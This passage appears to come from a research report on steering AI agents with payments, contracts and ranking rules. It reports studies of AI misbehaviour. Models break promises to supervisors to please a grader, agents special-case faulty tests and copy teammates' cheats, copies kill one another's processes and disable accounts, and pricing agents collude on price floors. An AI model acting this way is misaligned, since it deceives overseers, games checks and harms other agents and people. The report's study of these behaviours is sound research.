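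### Sharing the cost of a network

In network design, the overseer can promise a budget as a share of the total cost. *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies* (Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2011) considers agents that each need a path through a network. A subsidy pays part of a link's cost, and the link's users split the rest equally. The overseer wants the cheapest network that connects everyone, but an agent may prefer a different path if its own share would be lower.

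If the overseer specifies the network, a linear program can find in polynomial time the smallest subsidies that make it an equilibrium. The problem becomes NP-hard if the overseer also has to choose the network, even in broadcast games, where every location except a central root has one agent and each agent needs a path to the root. The overseer can quickly find a cheapest network in these games, but there may be many, and deciding whether any of them is an equilibrium without subsidies is NP-hard.

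The proof uses bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into bins. Each bin becomes a chain of links to the root, with a direct link as an alternative. The agent at the far end of the chain stays on it only if enough other agents share its cost. Each item becomes a cluster of agents that must all join the same chain. There are just enough agents to keep every chain stable, so a stable cheapest network exists only if the clusters fill all the chains exactly.

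Augustine and colleagues also prove that, in any broadcast game, an overseer can make any cheapest network an equilibrium by spending at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of that network's cost. The overseer can pick any cheapest network and solve the linear program to stay within this budget, even though it can't easily tell whether another cheapest network would have needed no subsidy. Like the additive bound for transition paths, this bound limits spending but doesn't guarantee that it is within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

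A ring shows why the share can be so high. Suppose ten agents and the root form a ring of 11 links that cost 1 each. Any ten links make a cheapest network. If the overseer leaves out one of the links next to the root, the agent at the far end reaches the root through all ten remaining links. It pays for the first link alone, splits the second with one other agent, and so on, so it pays 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, while the missing link would cost it only 1.

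A subsidy helps this agent most on links with few users, so the overseer pays for the three links furthest from the root and about 38 per cent of the fourth. The subsidy totals 3.38, or 34 per cent of the cost of the network, and reduces the agent's cost to 1. With 100 agents the subsidy is 36.5 per cent of the network's cost, and this share approaches 1/e as the ring grows. But if the overseer leaves out the link opposite the root, the ten agents form two chains of five and no one gains by switching. That network costs the same to build and needs no subsidy. The best choice of links is obvious in a ring, but the bin-packing proof shows that it can be very hard to find in other networks.

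If the overseer must pay for all or none of each link, rather than part of it, the guarantee is weaker and the smallest subsidy is harder to compute. Even when a particular cheapest network is specified, no fast method can approximate that subsidy within any factor unless P = NP. Some networks need a subsidy of at least 61 per cent of their total cost, and Augustine and colleagues leave open whether less than 100 per cent is always enough.

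All these subsidies make the desired network an equilibrium, but other equilibria may remain. The 37 per cent subsidy is enough to keep agents in the desired network once they are there, but it may not be enough to move them there from another network.

An overseer that faces many similar games may not have to compute optimal subsidies for each one. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) proves that this computation is hard both in cost-sharing games and in games where agents maintain components of a shared system. It also shows that an overseer can learn a good subsidy scheme from a polynomial number of sample games and apply it to new games from the same source. The overseer still has to solve the optimisation problem for the sample games.

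### Paying agents to coordinate

*Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* gives a similar guarantee for agents that gain from making the same choice, such as firms that adopt a common technology. Each agent has its own preferences among the options and also benefits when certain other agents choose the same one. With more than two options, finding the outcome with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

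Small payments can make a large difference in such games. Suppose there are ten agents, each with its own favourite option. A central agent earns 10 from choosing its favourite and another 10 for every agent that matches its choice. Each of the other nine earns 2 from choosing its favourite and 1 from matching the central agent. Without payments, those nine always choose their own favourites, and the total payoff is at most 29. If all ten choose the central agent's favourite, the total is 109. Each of the nine would then gain 1 by switching to its own favourite, so the overseer has to pay them 9 in total, or about 8 per cent of the total payoff. The payments have to continue because this outcome is not an equilibrium without them.

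The payments needed to stabilise the best outcome never exceed the total the agents would earn if each chose its favourite option and got nothing from coordination. The overseer can turn this into a budget by first running a fast algorithm that finds a nearly stable outcome, in which no agent can increase its payoff by more than about 62 per cent by switching. If the total payoff in that outcome is a share ρ of the best possible total, payments of at most ρ/0.618 of the best possible total are enough to stabilise the best outcome. For example, if ρ is one tenth, the overseer needs at most about 16 per cent of the best possible total. If ρ is large, the budget may be too high to be useful, but the overseer already has a good outcome that is nearly stable.

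Finding the best outcome is NP-hard, so the overseer may not be able to do it. It can instead use a fast algorithm to find an outcome with at least 85 per cent of the best total payoff, and the same budget is enough to stabilise that outcome.

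## Experiments with payments among language-model agents

In the formal models, a payoff is a number that an agent tries to increase. A language model has no bank account, so a side payment must take another form. Its developer can reward it during training. Someone can also offer it points or money in a prompt, or pay the person or company that runs it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of these payments change behaviour much more than others.

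### Reward during training

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to pursue high scores instead of the developers' aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from different stages of a training run without safety training.

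One copy of each version was trained on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. A second copy was trained on invented documents that swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
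|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mainly on what it had learned about the grader. The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps by drawing the model's attention to honesty. The trend was similar in coding tests, however, where the model's programming style increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences as training went on, while its choices between users' and developers' preferences changed little. Training a model to cheat on tests had a larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

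An overseer that controls training can change behaviour through reward. But the agent acts on its beliefs about the reward, so a new payment rule has no effect until the agent learns about it. The overseer can also reward only what the grader can verify. If two agents earn reward for reports that look thorough, they may settle on writing such reports without doing the checks.

The payments may also be harder to withdraw than in the stag hunt, where the game's own payoffs keep the agents cooperating. An agent that pursues only a grader's approval may have no reason to stay at the target once nobody grades it, and Højmark and colleagues argue that such models could behave badly without oversight.

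### Tips and threats

In late 2023, a social media post suggested that language models give better answers when the user offers a tip. An early test, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), offered GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tips of $1 to $1,000. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 newer models on eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. The models answered 68.6 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer, and 68.1 per cent when it ruled out payment. The difference was not statistically significant.

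Belotti and colleagues suggest this happens because a model always works at full effort, since the prompt doesn't alter the underlying computation. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) report evidence against this explanation in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and a panel of other models compared the results in pairs without seeing the prompts. When only one of the two prompts urged the model to do its best, the panel preferred the work from that prompt in 76.8 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner.

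Promising the models outcomes they tended to choose had no such effect. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. These choices predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Offering to fund a harmful cause made the work worse than offering nothing.

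These tests measure how well a model works, but steering depends on which action an agent chooses. Offers may influence choices more than performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to pick one of two tasks and carry it out. Attaching a promised $1,000 reward or a threat of punishment to one task made the models substantially more likely to pick it. The same kinds of prompt had mixed effects on how well the models did the work. In four of the five models, a threat to take money away improved performance more than a promise to give it.

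### Points that count towards a score

An agent instructed to maximise a score can take a payment into account. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had pairs of agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the values they claimed to place on them, so an agent got more by exaggerating. Some versions subtracted a penalty from an agent's score for misstating its value. When the penalty was 250, more than an agent could gain by lying, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning, barely changed its behaviour.

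In four other settings, the incentive restated an aim the agent already had. For example, one prompt told an agent sorting email how a company would measure its performance. These statements had little effect on average, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded noticeably to the email incentive. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive has to change the reward or the structure of the task to work. The settings also used different measures of manipulation, so comparisons of incentive strength across them are approximate.

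The wording of the objective can also determine how far ahead an agent plans. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied Gemini Pro agents that bid for shares of a resource. When the prompt told them to consider only the current round, they reached the Nash equilibrium, as myopic agents would. In a two-agent example, each agent bids 0.5 at this equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, their shares stay the same and each earns 0.9.

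The agents lowered their bids together when the prompt described a ten-round game and explained the benefit of doing so. That prompt also told them how to signal cooperation and punish a high bidder, so the test doesn't show that they would have found the strategy alone. Still, a few lines of text can make agents plan for later rounds instead of responding to the previous one, so an overseer that calculated its payments for myopic agents could get a very different response than it expected. The lower bids also came at the expense of the resource's seller, so cooperation among agents isn't always what an overseer wants.

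### Money for the owner

Paying an agent's owner can work even if payments don't affect the model's behaviour, because the owner can change the prompt or switch to another model. Belotti and colleagues calculated what a person could earn by using a model to answer 20 questions at $0.25 per correct answer. After the cost of running the model, the average gain ranged from $2.66 with o3 to $3.92 with GPT-5.4. The most accurate single model scored 82.5 per cent, and choosing the best model for each task would raise accuracy to 93.1 per cent.

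These are calculations about profit-seeking owners, not observations of real owners. They suggest that an overseer could change a group's behaviour by paying owners, who would then replace their agents. This would work more slowly than the payments in the formal models, because each adjustment requires an owner to notice the difference in earnings and act on it.

### Six models in four social dilemmas

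The most direct test of payments among language-model agents is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own total points. Every possible combination of models played each game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

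The four games are social dilemmas, in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates but each agent has an incentive not to:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The lower price earns its seller a bonus of 2 and costs the other seller 2.
- In the public goods game, three agents each decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
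- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more with another, which decides whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues compared how agents play with no mechanism and with each of several mechanisms. With repetition, the same agents meet again and see one another's recent actions. With reputation, agents meet new partners but see their records. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its choice. For instance, it can cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. A contract makes agents pay one another depending on what they do.

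The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0 per cent (everyone defects) to 100 per cent (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after simulated selection among the models.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, only partners' own records | 32% | – |
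| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. In theory, every mechanism in the table has an equilibrium with full cooperation if repeated encounters are likely to continue and the agents can see enough of the history. The large differences therefore come from how the agents responded. Extra information about reputation seemed to make cooperation less likely.

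### How the agents wrote contracts

Each agent first proposed a contract by assigning a whole number to each action. A positive number meant an agent taking that action would collect that many points from the others, and a negative number meant it would pay them. Each agent then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random, and took effect only if all the agents signed it.

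A suitable contract for the prisoner's dilemma gives 2 points to an agent that cooperates, paid by its partner:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with the contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with the contract | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns an agent 1 point more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. When both cooperate, the two transfers cancel out and each keeps its 2 points.

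The agents usually succeeded in writing such contracts. Their proposals made cooperation weakly dominant (the standard used in k-implementation) in 94 per cent of cases in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83 per cent of the time and the other models' only 50 to 67 per cent.

One good proposal can be enough, because the agents can vote for it. In most games, at least one proposal received every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and agents signed the winning contracts even more often. Once a contract is signed, choosing an action is easy, whereas an agent in a repeated game still has to judge how its partner will react. Each agent has at most four actions in these games, so the results don't show whether agents could find good contracts in games large enough for the calculation to be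 hard.

High average welfare can hide large losses for one agent. In the public goods game with contracts, the agents earned 1.44 on average out of a possible 1.5, but Claude earned only 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The estimate of Claude's earnings is very uncertain, but the transfers clearly moved points between models, and Gemini without reasoning earned more on average than it would have from full cooperation alone.

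### Selection among models

To simulate users switching to models that earn more, Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the recorded payoffs. The simulation starts with equal shares of all six models. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less.

Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and welfare fell from 7 to 2 per cent. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removed models that did poorly under those rules, and cooperation became almost universal. A model's early payoff was a poor predictor of its later payoff. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff in the mixed population but the second-lowest after the population adapted.

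The simulation suggests that paying owners could reinforce cooperation, but only if the mechanism is already in place. It also assumes that users care only about points and can all switch freely among the same six models. In a real market, some owners might keep a weaker model because it is cheaper, and their agents would continue to disrupt the others.

### Contracts in the stag hunt

In all four dilemmas, the only Nash equilibrium is the uncooperative outcome, so cooperation can't last without a mechanism. Moving agents between two existing equilibria is a different problem. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt as a check, and contracts were the least effective mechanism in that game.

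| Mechanism | Average of all models | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Contract | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Mediator | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.81 |
| Repetition | 4.79 | 4.38 | 4.94 |
| Reputation, only partners' own records | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

Contracts helped the average model, but GPT-4o and Qwen still earned far less than the 5 that full cooperation earns, even though a simple contract could have made cooperation the dominant strategy. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Showing agents that others had cooperated before solved the problem almost completely, probably because an agent in a stag hunt only needs to expect the others to cooperate to have reason to do so itself.

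Publishing agents' records could therefore sometimes be cheaper and more reliable for an overseer than arranging payments. But reputation did much worse in the social dilemmas, so the overseer first has to know whether the target is already an equilibrium. The two models that struggled with contracts were among the weakest tested, and developers have since released more capable models, which may handle contracts better.

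A mechanism can also leave the bad outcome stable. If every agent expects the others to reject the contract and defect, no agent gains by signing alone. Agents in the benchmark usually avoided this equilibrium, but the rules don't exclude it.

### Who pays for a contract

The contracts only move points between agents, so an overseer has to observe the agents' actions and enforce the payments but doesn't have to fund them. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, an overseer would have to pay each agent 1 in every round to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because each could gain 1 by defecting. A contract removes this cost because it can also penalise a defector.

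The savings depend on the agents agreeing to the contracts. Agents that maximise their own points have no reason to propose or sign a contract that makes them all worse off, even if the result would be safer. Agents that gain by covering up each other's mistakes could use an enforceable contract to punish whichever agent reports one first. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion at the expense of others. An overseer that enforces contracts would need to review what the contracts reward, or write them itself and find another way to get the agents to accept them.

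### Why one-sided offers can fail

Unanimous signing also prevents agents from using payments against one another. In 2005, the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that agents can end up worse off overall when each can make binding promises of payment on its own, simultaneously and without a limit, before anyone acts. This can happen even in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium.

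Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when only agent 1 swerves. Suppose agent 1 promises to pay agent 2 a sum of 20 only in that case. Swerving while agent 2 goes straight would then leave agent 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash. Agent 1 now does best by going straight whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 has to swerve. Agent 1 gets 2 instead of 1, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Like an overseer's conditional promises, this promise changes behaviour without being paid out, but it benefits only the agent that makes it.

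A one-sided offer can also take advantage of the agent that receives it:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Agent 1: B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without payments, both agents choose A and earn nothing. If both chose B, agent 1 would have plenty to share. However, when agent 1 plays B, it has to offer agent 2 only 1 to make B as good as A. Agent 2 would then end up with −2, which is worse than the 0 it earns without payments.

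### Making promises gradually

One solution is a final vote in which any agent can cancel all the promises. This resembles the unanimous signing in the benchmark, but Geffner and colleagues consider it unrealistic to let agents cancel other agents' binding contracts. They instead propose that agents make promises in rounds. In each round, every agent can add promises up to a small cap. Everyone sees the promises, and another round begins only if all the agents agree. When the rounds end, the agents play the game with all the promises in force.

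In the last example, let the cap be 1. Agent 1 promises 1 more for joint B in each of six rounds, and then both agents choose B. Agent 1 earns 10 − 6 = 4 and agent 2 earns −3 + 6 = 3. If either agent departs from the plan, both stop making promises and choose A, which earns them 0.

The cap on promises makes this threat credible. When both agents play A, an agent that switches alone loses 2, and one agent's promises in a single round can change a payoff by at most 1. So an agent can't make switching worthwhile before the other agent can stop the process. Without the cap, an agent could change the payoffs as much as it liked in one move, as in Chicken.

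Geffner and colleagues prove that this method works very generally. If some outcome and division of the payoffs has the highest possible total and gives every agent more than an existing equilibrium does, the agents can reach it through gradual promises that form an equilibrium at every stage. Some games with exact ties are exceptions, such as this one:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
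|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Agent 1: C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to play A, but their total payoff is highest when both play C. When agent 1 plays A, agent 2 is indifferent between A and B. Agent 1 can promise agent 2 a tiny payment for choosing B in that case, which makes B agent 2's best action whatever agent 1 does. Both agents then play B, and agent 1 earns 9 instead of the 6 it would get if both played C. The threat to return to A fails because, after even the smallest such promise, both playing A is no longer an equilibrium.

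The theorem shows only that agents can reach a better outcome; they may still disagree about how to divide the gains, or stop after the first round. Geffner and colleagues argue that stopping early does little harm, because small promises can't move the agents far from where they started. They did not test the process with language models. GPT-4o and Qwen had difficulty with a single contract, which suggests that some agents would struggle with many rounds of promises.

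The guarantee also applies only to outcomes that benefit every agent and have the highest total payoff. If the overseer's target is safer but worse for the agents, they have no surplus to share, and the overseer must provide the incentive itself.

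## Which deployments resemble the tractable cases

An overseer can compute the cheapest stepwise payments quickly if it knows every payoff, if one central agent interacts with identical outer agents, and if there are few agents or few actions. Real groups of AI agents meet only some of these conditions.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two useful test cases. In one, teams of 10 to 80 copies of the same Claude model spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared code repository. Some teams had instructions to treat one copy as the "CEO" and take assignments from it. In the other, three to eight agents sold a product that cost each of them the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

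A third case is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace where Claude agents traded personal belongings for a week on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part and that each agent had its own instructions, based on an interview with its owner. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that more than 500 items were listed.

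| | Coding team | Marketplace | Pricing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10–80 copies of one model | 69, each with its own instructions | 3–8, with equal costs |
| Actions | Any change to the code | Any offer on over 500 items | Any price |
| One central counterpart | Only under the "CEO" instructions | No | No |
| Preferences on a line | No | No | Prices lie on a line, but profits jump |
| Visible actions | Yes, in the repository | Yes, in the chat where agents traded | Prices, but perhaps not private messages |
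| Who could commit to pay | The developer | The organiser or the owners | The platform |

### Writing down the payoffs

An overseer needs a description of the game before it can compute anything. Twenty agents with two actions each have 2^20 (about a million) strategy profiles, and a full table lists every agent's payoff in each profile. Measuring the payoffs is harder than storing them. If each profile took one 12-hour run, like the coding teams' runs, doing them one after another would take about 1,400 years.

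The list is much shorter if the overseer can assume some structure:

| Assumption about 20 agents with two actions | Payoffs to list |
|---|---|
| None | 20,971,520 |
| Each agent responds to only three others | 320 |
| All agents are identical, and only the number taking each action matters | 40 |
| One central agent faces 19 identical outer agents | 8 |

Polevoy and Schweichhart (2023), in *Attaining Equilibria Using Control Sets*, point out that full payoff tables also make slow methods count as fast. A method that tries every subset of the agents runs in polynomial time if its input is the full table, but only because the table is exponentially long. They therefore assume that the overseer has a program that returns any agent's payoff for any profile.

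A language model also has far more than two actions. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe its actions as all the text it could produce, a set with no natural limit. Researchers usually replace this set with a short menu, such as a few tones of voice. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn that an equilibrium computed for a menu may not predict much about behaviour outside it.

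### Copies of one model

The coding team looks closest to the tractable case. If the overseer sorts behaviour into five kinds, 79 copies around a "CEO" have about 10^55 combinations of actions. Counting only how many copies do each kind leaves 1.8 million arrangements, which a laptop can search.

However, the copies respond to each other as well as to the "CEO", because two copies that edit the same file can make conflicting changes. In the 80-agent runs, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, respectively, and merged few of them into the main version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each copy kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. The instructions made little difference, so naming a "CEO" is not enough to make the others' behaviour depend on one central agent.

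Teams whose members work on separate tasks are closer to the tractable cases. Anthropic also had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while a separate arbiter decided whether each report was new and valid. One agent's missed bug did not undermine another agent's work. Claude Code, a coding tool in which a main agent delegates subtasks to subagents, has a similar structure. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists it among several systems that run multiple copies of a model on one problem.

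Copies of a model can still have different payoffs, because their instructions set their goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began killing one another's processes and disabling accounts. The conflict ended in a truce in 98 per cent of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or did not end.

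Copies with the same goal often act alike. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This complicates plans that need identical agents to do different things. The cheapest plan in the four-agent stag hunt pays two of the three outer agents. The overseer would have to address its offers to those two, because all three might accept a general offer.

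### Agents with different owners

Any two of the 69 agents in the marketplace could trade, so there were 2,346 possible pairs and no central agent. The agents also differed in ability. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market with different models, and that people with more advanced models got better results. Counting interchangeable agents therefore does not help here. Huang, Wang and colleagues leave both varied agents and multiple central agents to future work.

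The payoffs have a helpful structure, though, because an owner's gain from a deal depends mainly on the item and its price, not on what all 69 agents are doing. The interviews also recorded target prices, so an organiser would start with rough estimates of many values. But owners would have a reason to give false answers once payments depended on them.

Agents with different owners also need a reason to trust the offers. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a mediator announces recommended actions and payments, and legal enforcement makes them binding. An agent joins only if it expects to get at least as much as it could secure outside the scheme if the others treated it as badly as possible. The mediator assumes this worst case because an agent that doesn't know the others' payoffs can't predict how they would treat it if it left. An employer can easily make binding offers in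 an office market, but an outside overseer would need contracts with 69 owners or the help of whoever runs the market.

### A ranking rule as a payment

A platform can reward agents by deciding which ones people see, instead of paying them. Wang and colleagues model language-model agents that run social media accounts and choose which groups of people to speak for. An account gains from reaching large groups and loses from resembling other accounts. The platform's ranking and exposure rules determine how much each matters.

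Suppose there are four accounts, and the audience consists of a group with 80 per cent of the people and another with 20 per cent. If reach and originality have equal weight in their formula, there is an equilibrium in which each account gives 60 per cent of its attention to the larger group. If reach has more than five times the weight of originality, every account ignores the smaller group. The platform can calculate these outcomes by solving linear equations, because the model reduces open-ended text to a mixture of groups and assumes that payoffs are concave, meaning that they bend only downwards. (The formula also penalises inconsistency, but this penalty is constant when there are only two groups.)

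A sales platform could influence prices in the same way. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for a product, and 90 buyers will each pay up to 20 to any seller the platform shows them. If the platform shows all three equally, each does best to charge 20 and earns 300. The platform would prefer a price of 12, so it announces that it will show only sellers who charge 12 or less, if there are any. A seller that cut its price to 12 alone would get all 90 buyers but earn only 180, so all three stay at 20. If all three charged 12, each would earn 60, and none could gain by raising its price, because it would lose its buyers. The rule creates an equilibrium at 12 but does not move the sellers to it.

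An extra tier in the ranking does move them. The platform shows sellers who charge 12 or less if there are any, otherwise those who charge 14 or less, and otherwise everyone. Each cell gives one seller's profit:

| The other two charge | It charges 12 | It charges 14 | It charges 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | **360** | 300 |
| 14 | **180** | 120 | 0 |
| 12 | **60** | 0 | 0 |

Sellers that respond to the previous round go from 20 to 14 and then to 12. The rule acts as a payment along a transition path, except that the platform can never offer a seller more than all the buyers, so it needs the middle step at 14, and it must keep the rule in force, or the sellers would return to 20. If the platform takes a commission of 10 per cent, its income falls from 180 to 108 per round.

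The calculation is trivial here, and it stays manageable with more sellers if the platform rounds prices. Eight identical sellers with prices from $10 to $20 have about 26 quintillion possible combinations of prices if prices are set to the cent, but only 43,758 if they are rounded to the dollar. Although prices form a line, the fast method for agents on a line does not apply, because it requires payoffs that depend on the distance from a central agent, and a seller's profit can drop to zero when its price rises by a cent.

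The agents' foresight is a bigger obstacle. The sellers earn 300 each at the start and 60 at the end, so they do better if they all refuse the first step. Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on price floors by the third round when they had a private channel. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A ranking designed for myopic sellers could fail against agents like these.

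### Cheating that spreads through a team

Harmful patterns can also spread even when they don't benefit the group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments covered six frontier models, but in most of them the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

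When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record that showed each member's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

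Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and the record did not label any code as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When these honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Cheating also depended on the problem, since no agent cheated on a second problem.

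These were all programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm, partly through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have mostly encouraged those agents rather than led others to start cheating.

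### Does best response describe this behaviour?

In Vaid's main experiments, code that passed the visible tests was accepted regardless of what teammates submitted, so a teammate's cheating did not change what an agent would gain by cheating. An agent that already knew its payoffs and how to cheat would have the same best response before and after seeing a teammate cheat.

Part of the effect could come from what the agents learned. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. This fits agents that respond to rewards once they know about them. A teammate's cheat also shows how to cheat. When lone agents were given an example of working cheat code with no named author, cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

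Other results are harder to reconcile with fixed payoffs. Agents often copied cheats that had been rejected or penalised. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt.

An overseer could try to repair the game-theoretic model by adding a payoff for matching one's teammates. The game would then have two equilibria, one honest and one dishonest, much like the stag hunt. But the size of that payoff would have to change with the wording of the record. Best response also predicts that agents in the same position act the same way unless they are indifferent, but 58 per cent of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat. A model in which incentives change the probability of cheating would fit better. Vaid did not offer payments for honesty, so the experiments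 give no estimate of what the overseer would have to pay.

### Changing the rules

Changing the criteria for accepting code addresses this kind of cheating more directly than paying agents not to cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove most of the reward for fitting code to a faulty visible test. These experiments did not test the proposal, but it requires no knowledge of the agents' payoffs.

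The timing of information also matters. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before anyone's cheat had been accepted, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the same warning came after an acceptance, 82 per cent cheated. In a team with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Some rules can remove a bad equilibrium. When Anthropic's agents shared a system with limited bandwidth, they flooded it with automated requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A limit on requests per agent would remove the gain from flooding, but only the system's operator could impose it.

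### Retraining

A developer can try to change how agents behave in every team at once. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists copying cheats in one setting may copy them in another.

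Epoch AI expects developers to train agents to work together instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Anthropic's results suggest that this takes deliberate effort, since its more capable models were not always better at resolving conflicts, and some locked other agents out before making peace. An overseer that does not control the models, such as a marketplace whose users bring their own agents, cannot retrain them.

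### Controlling some of the agents

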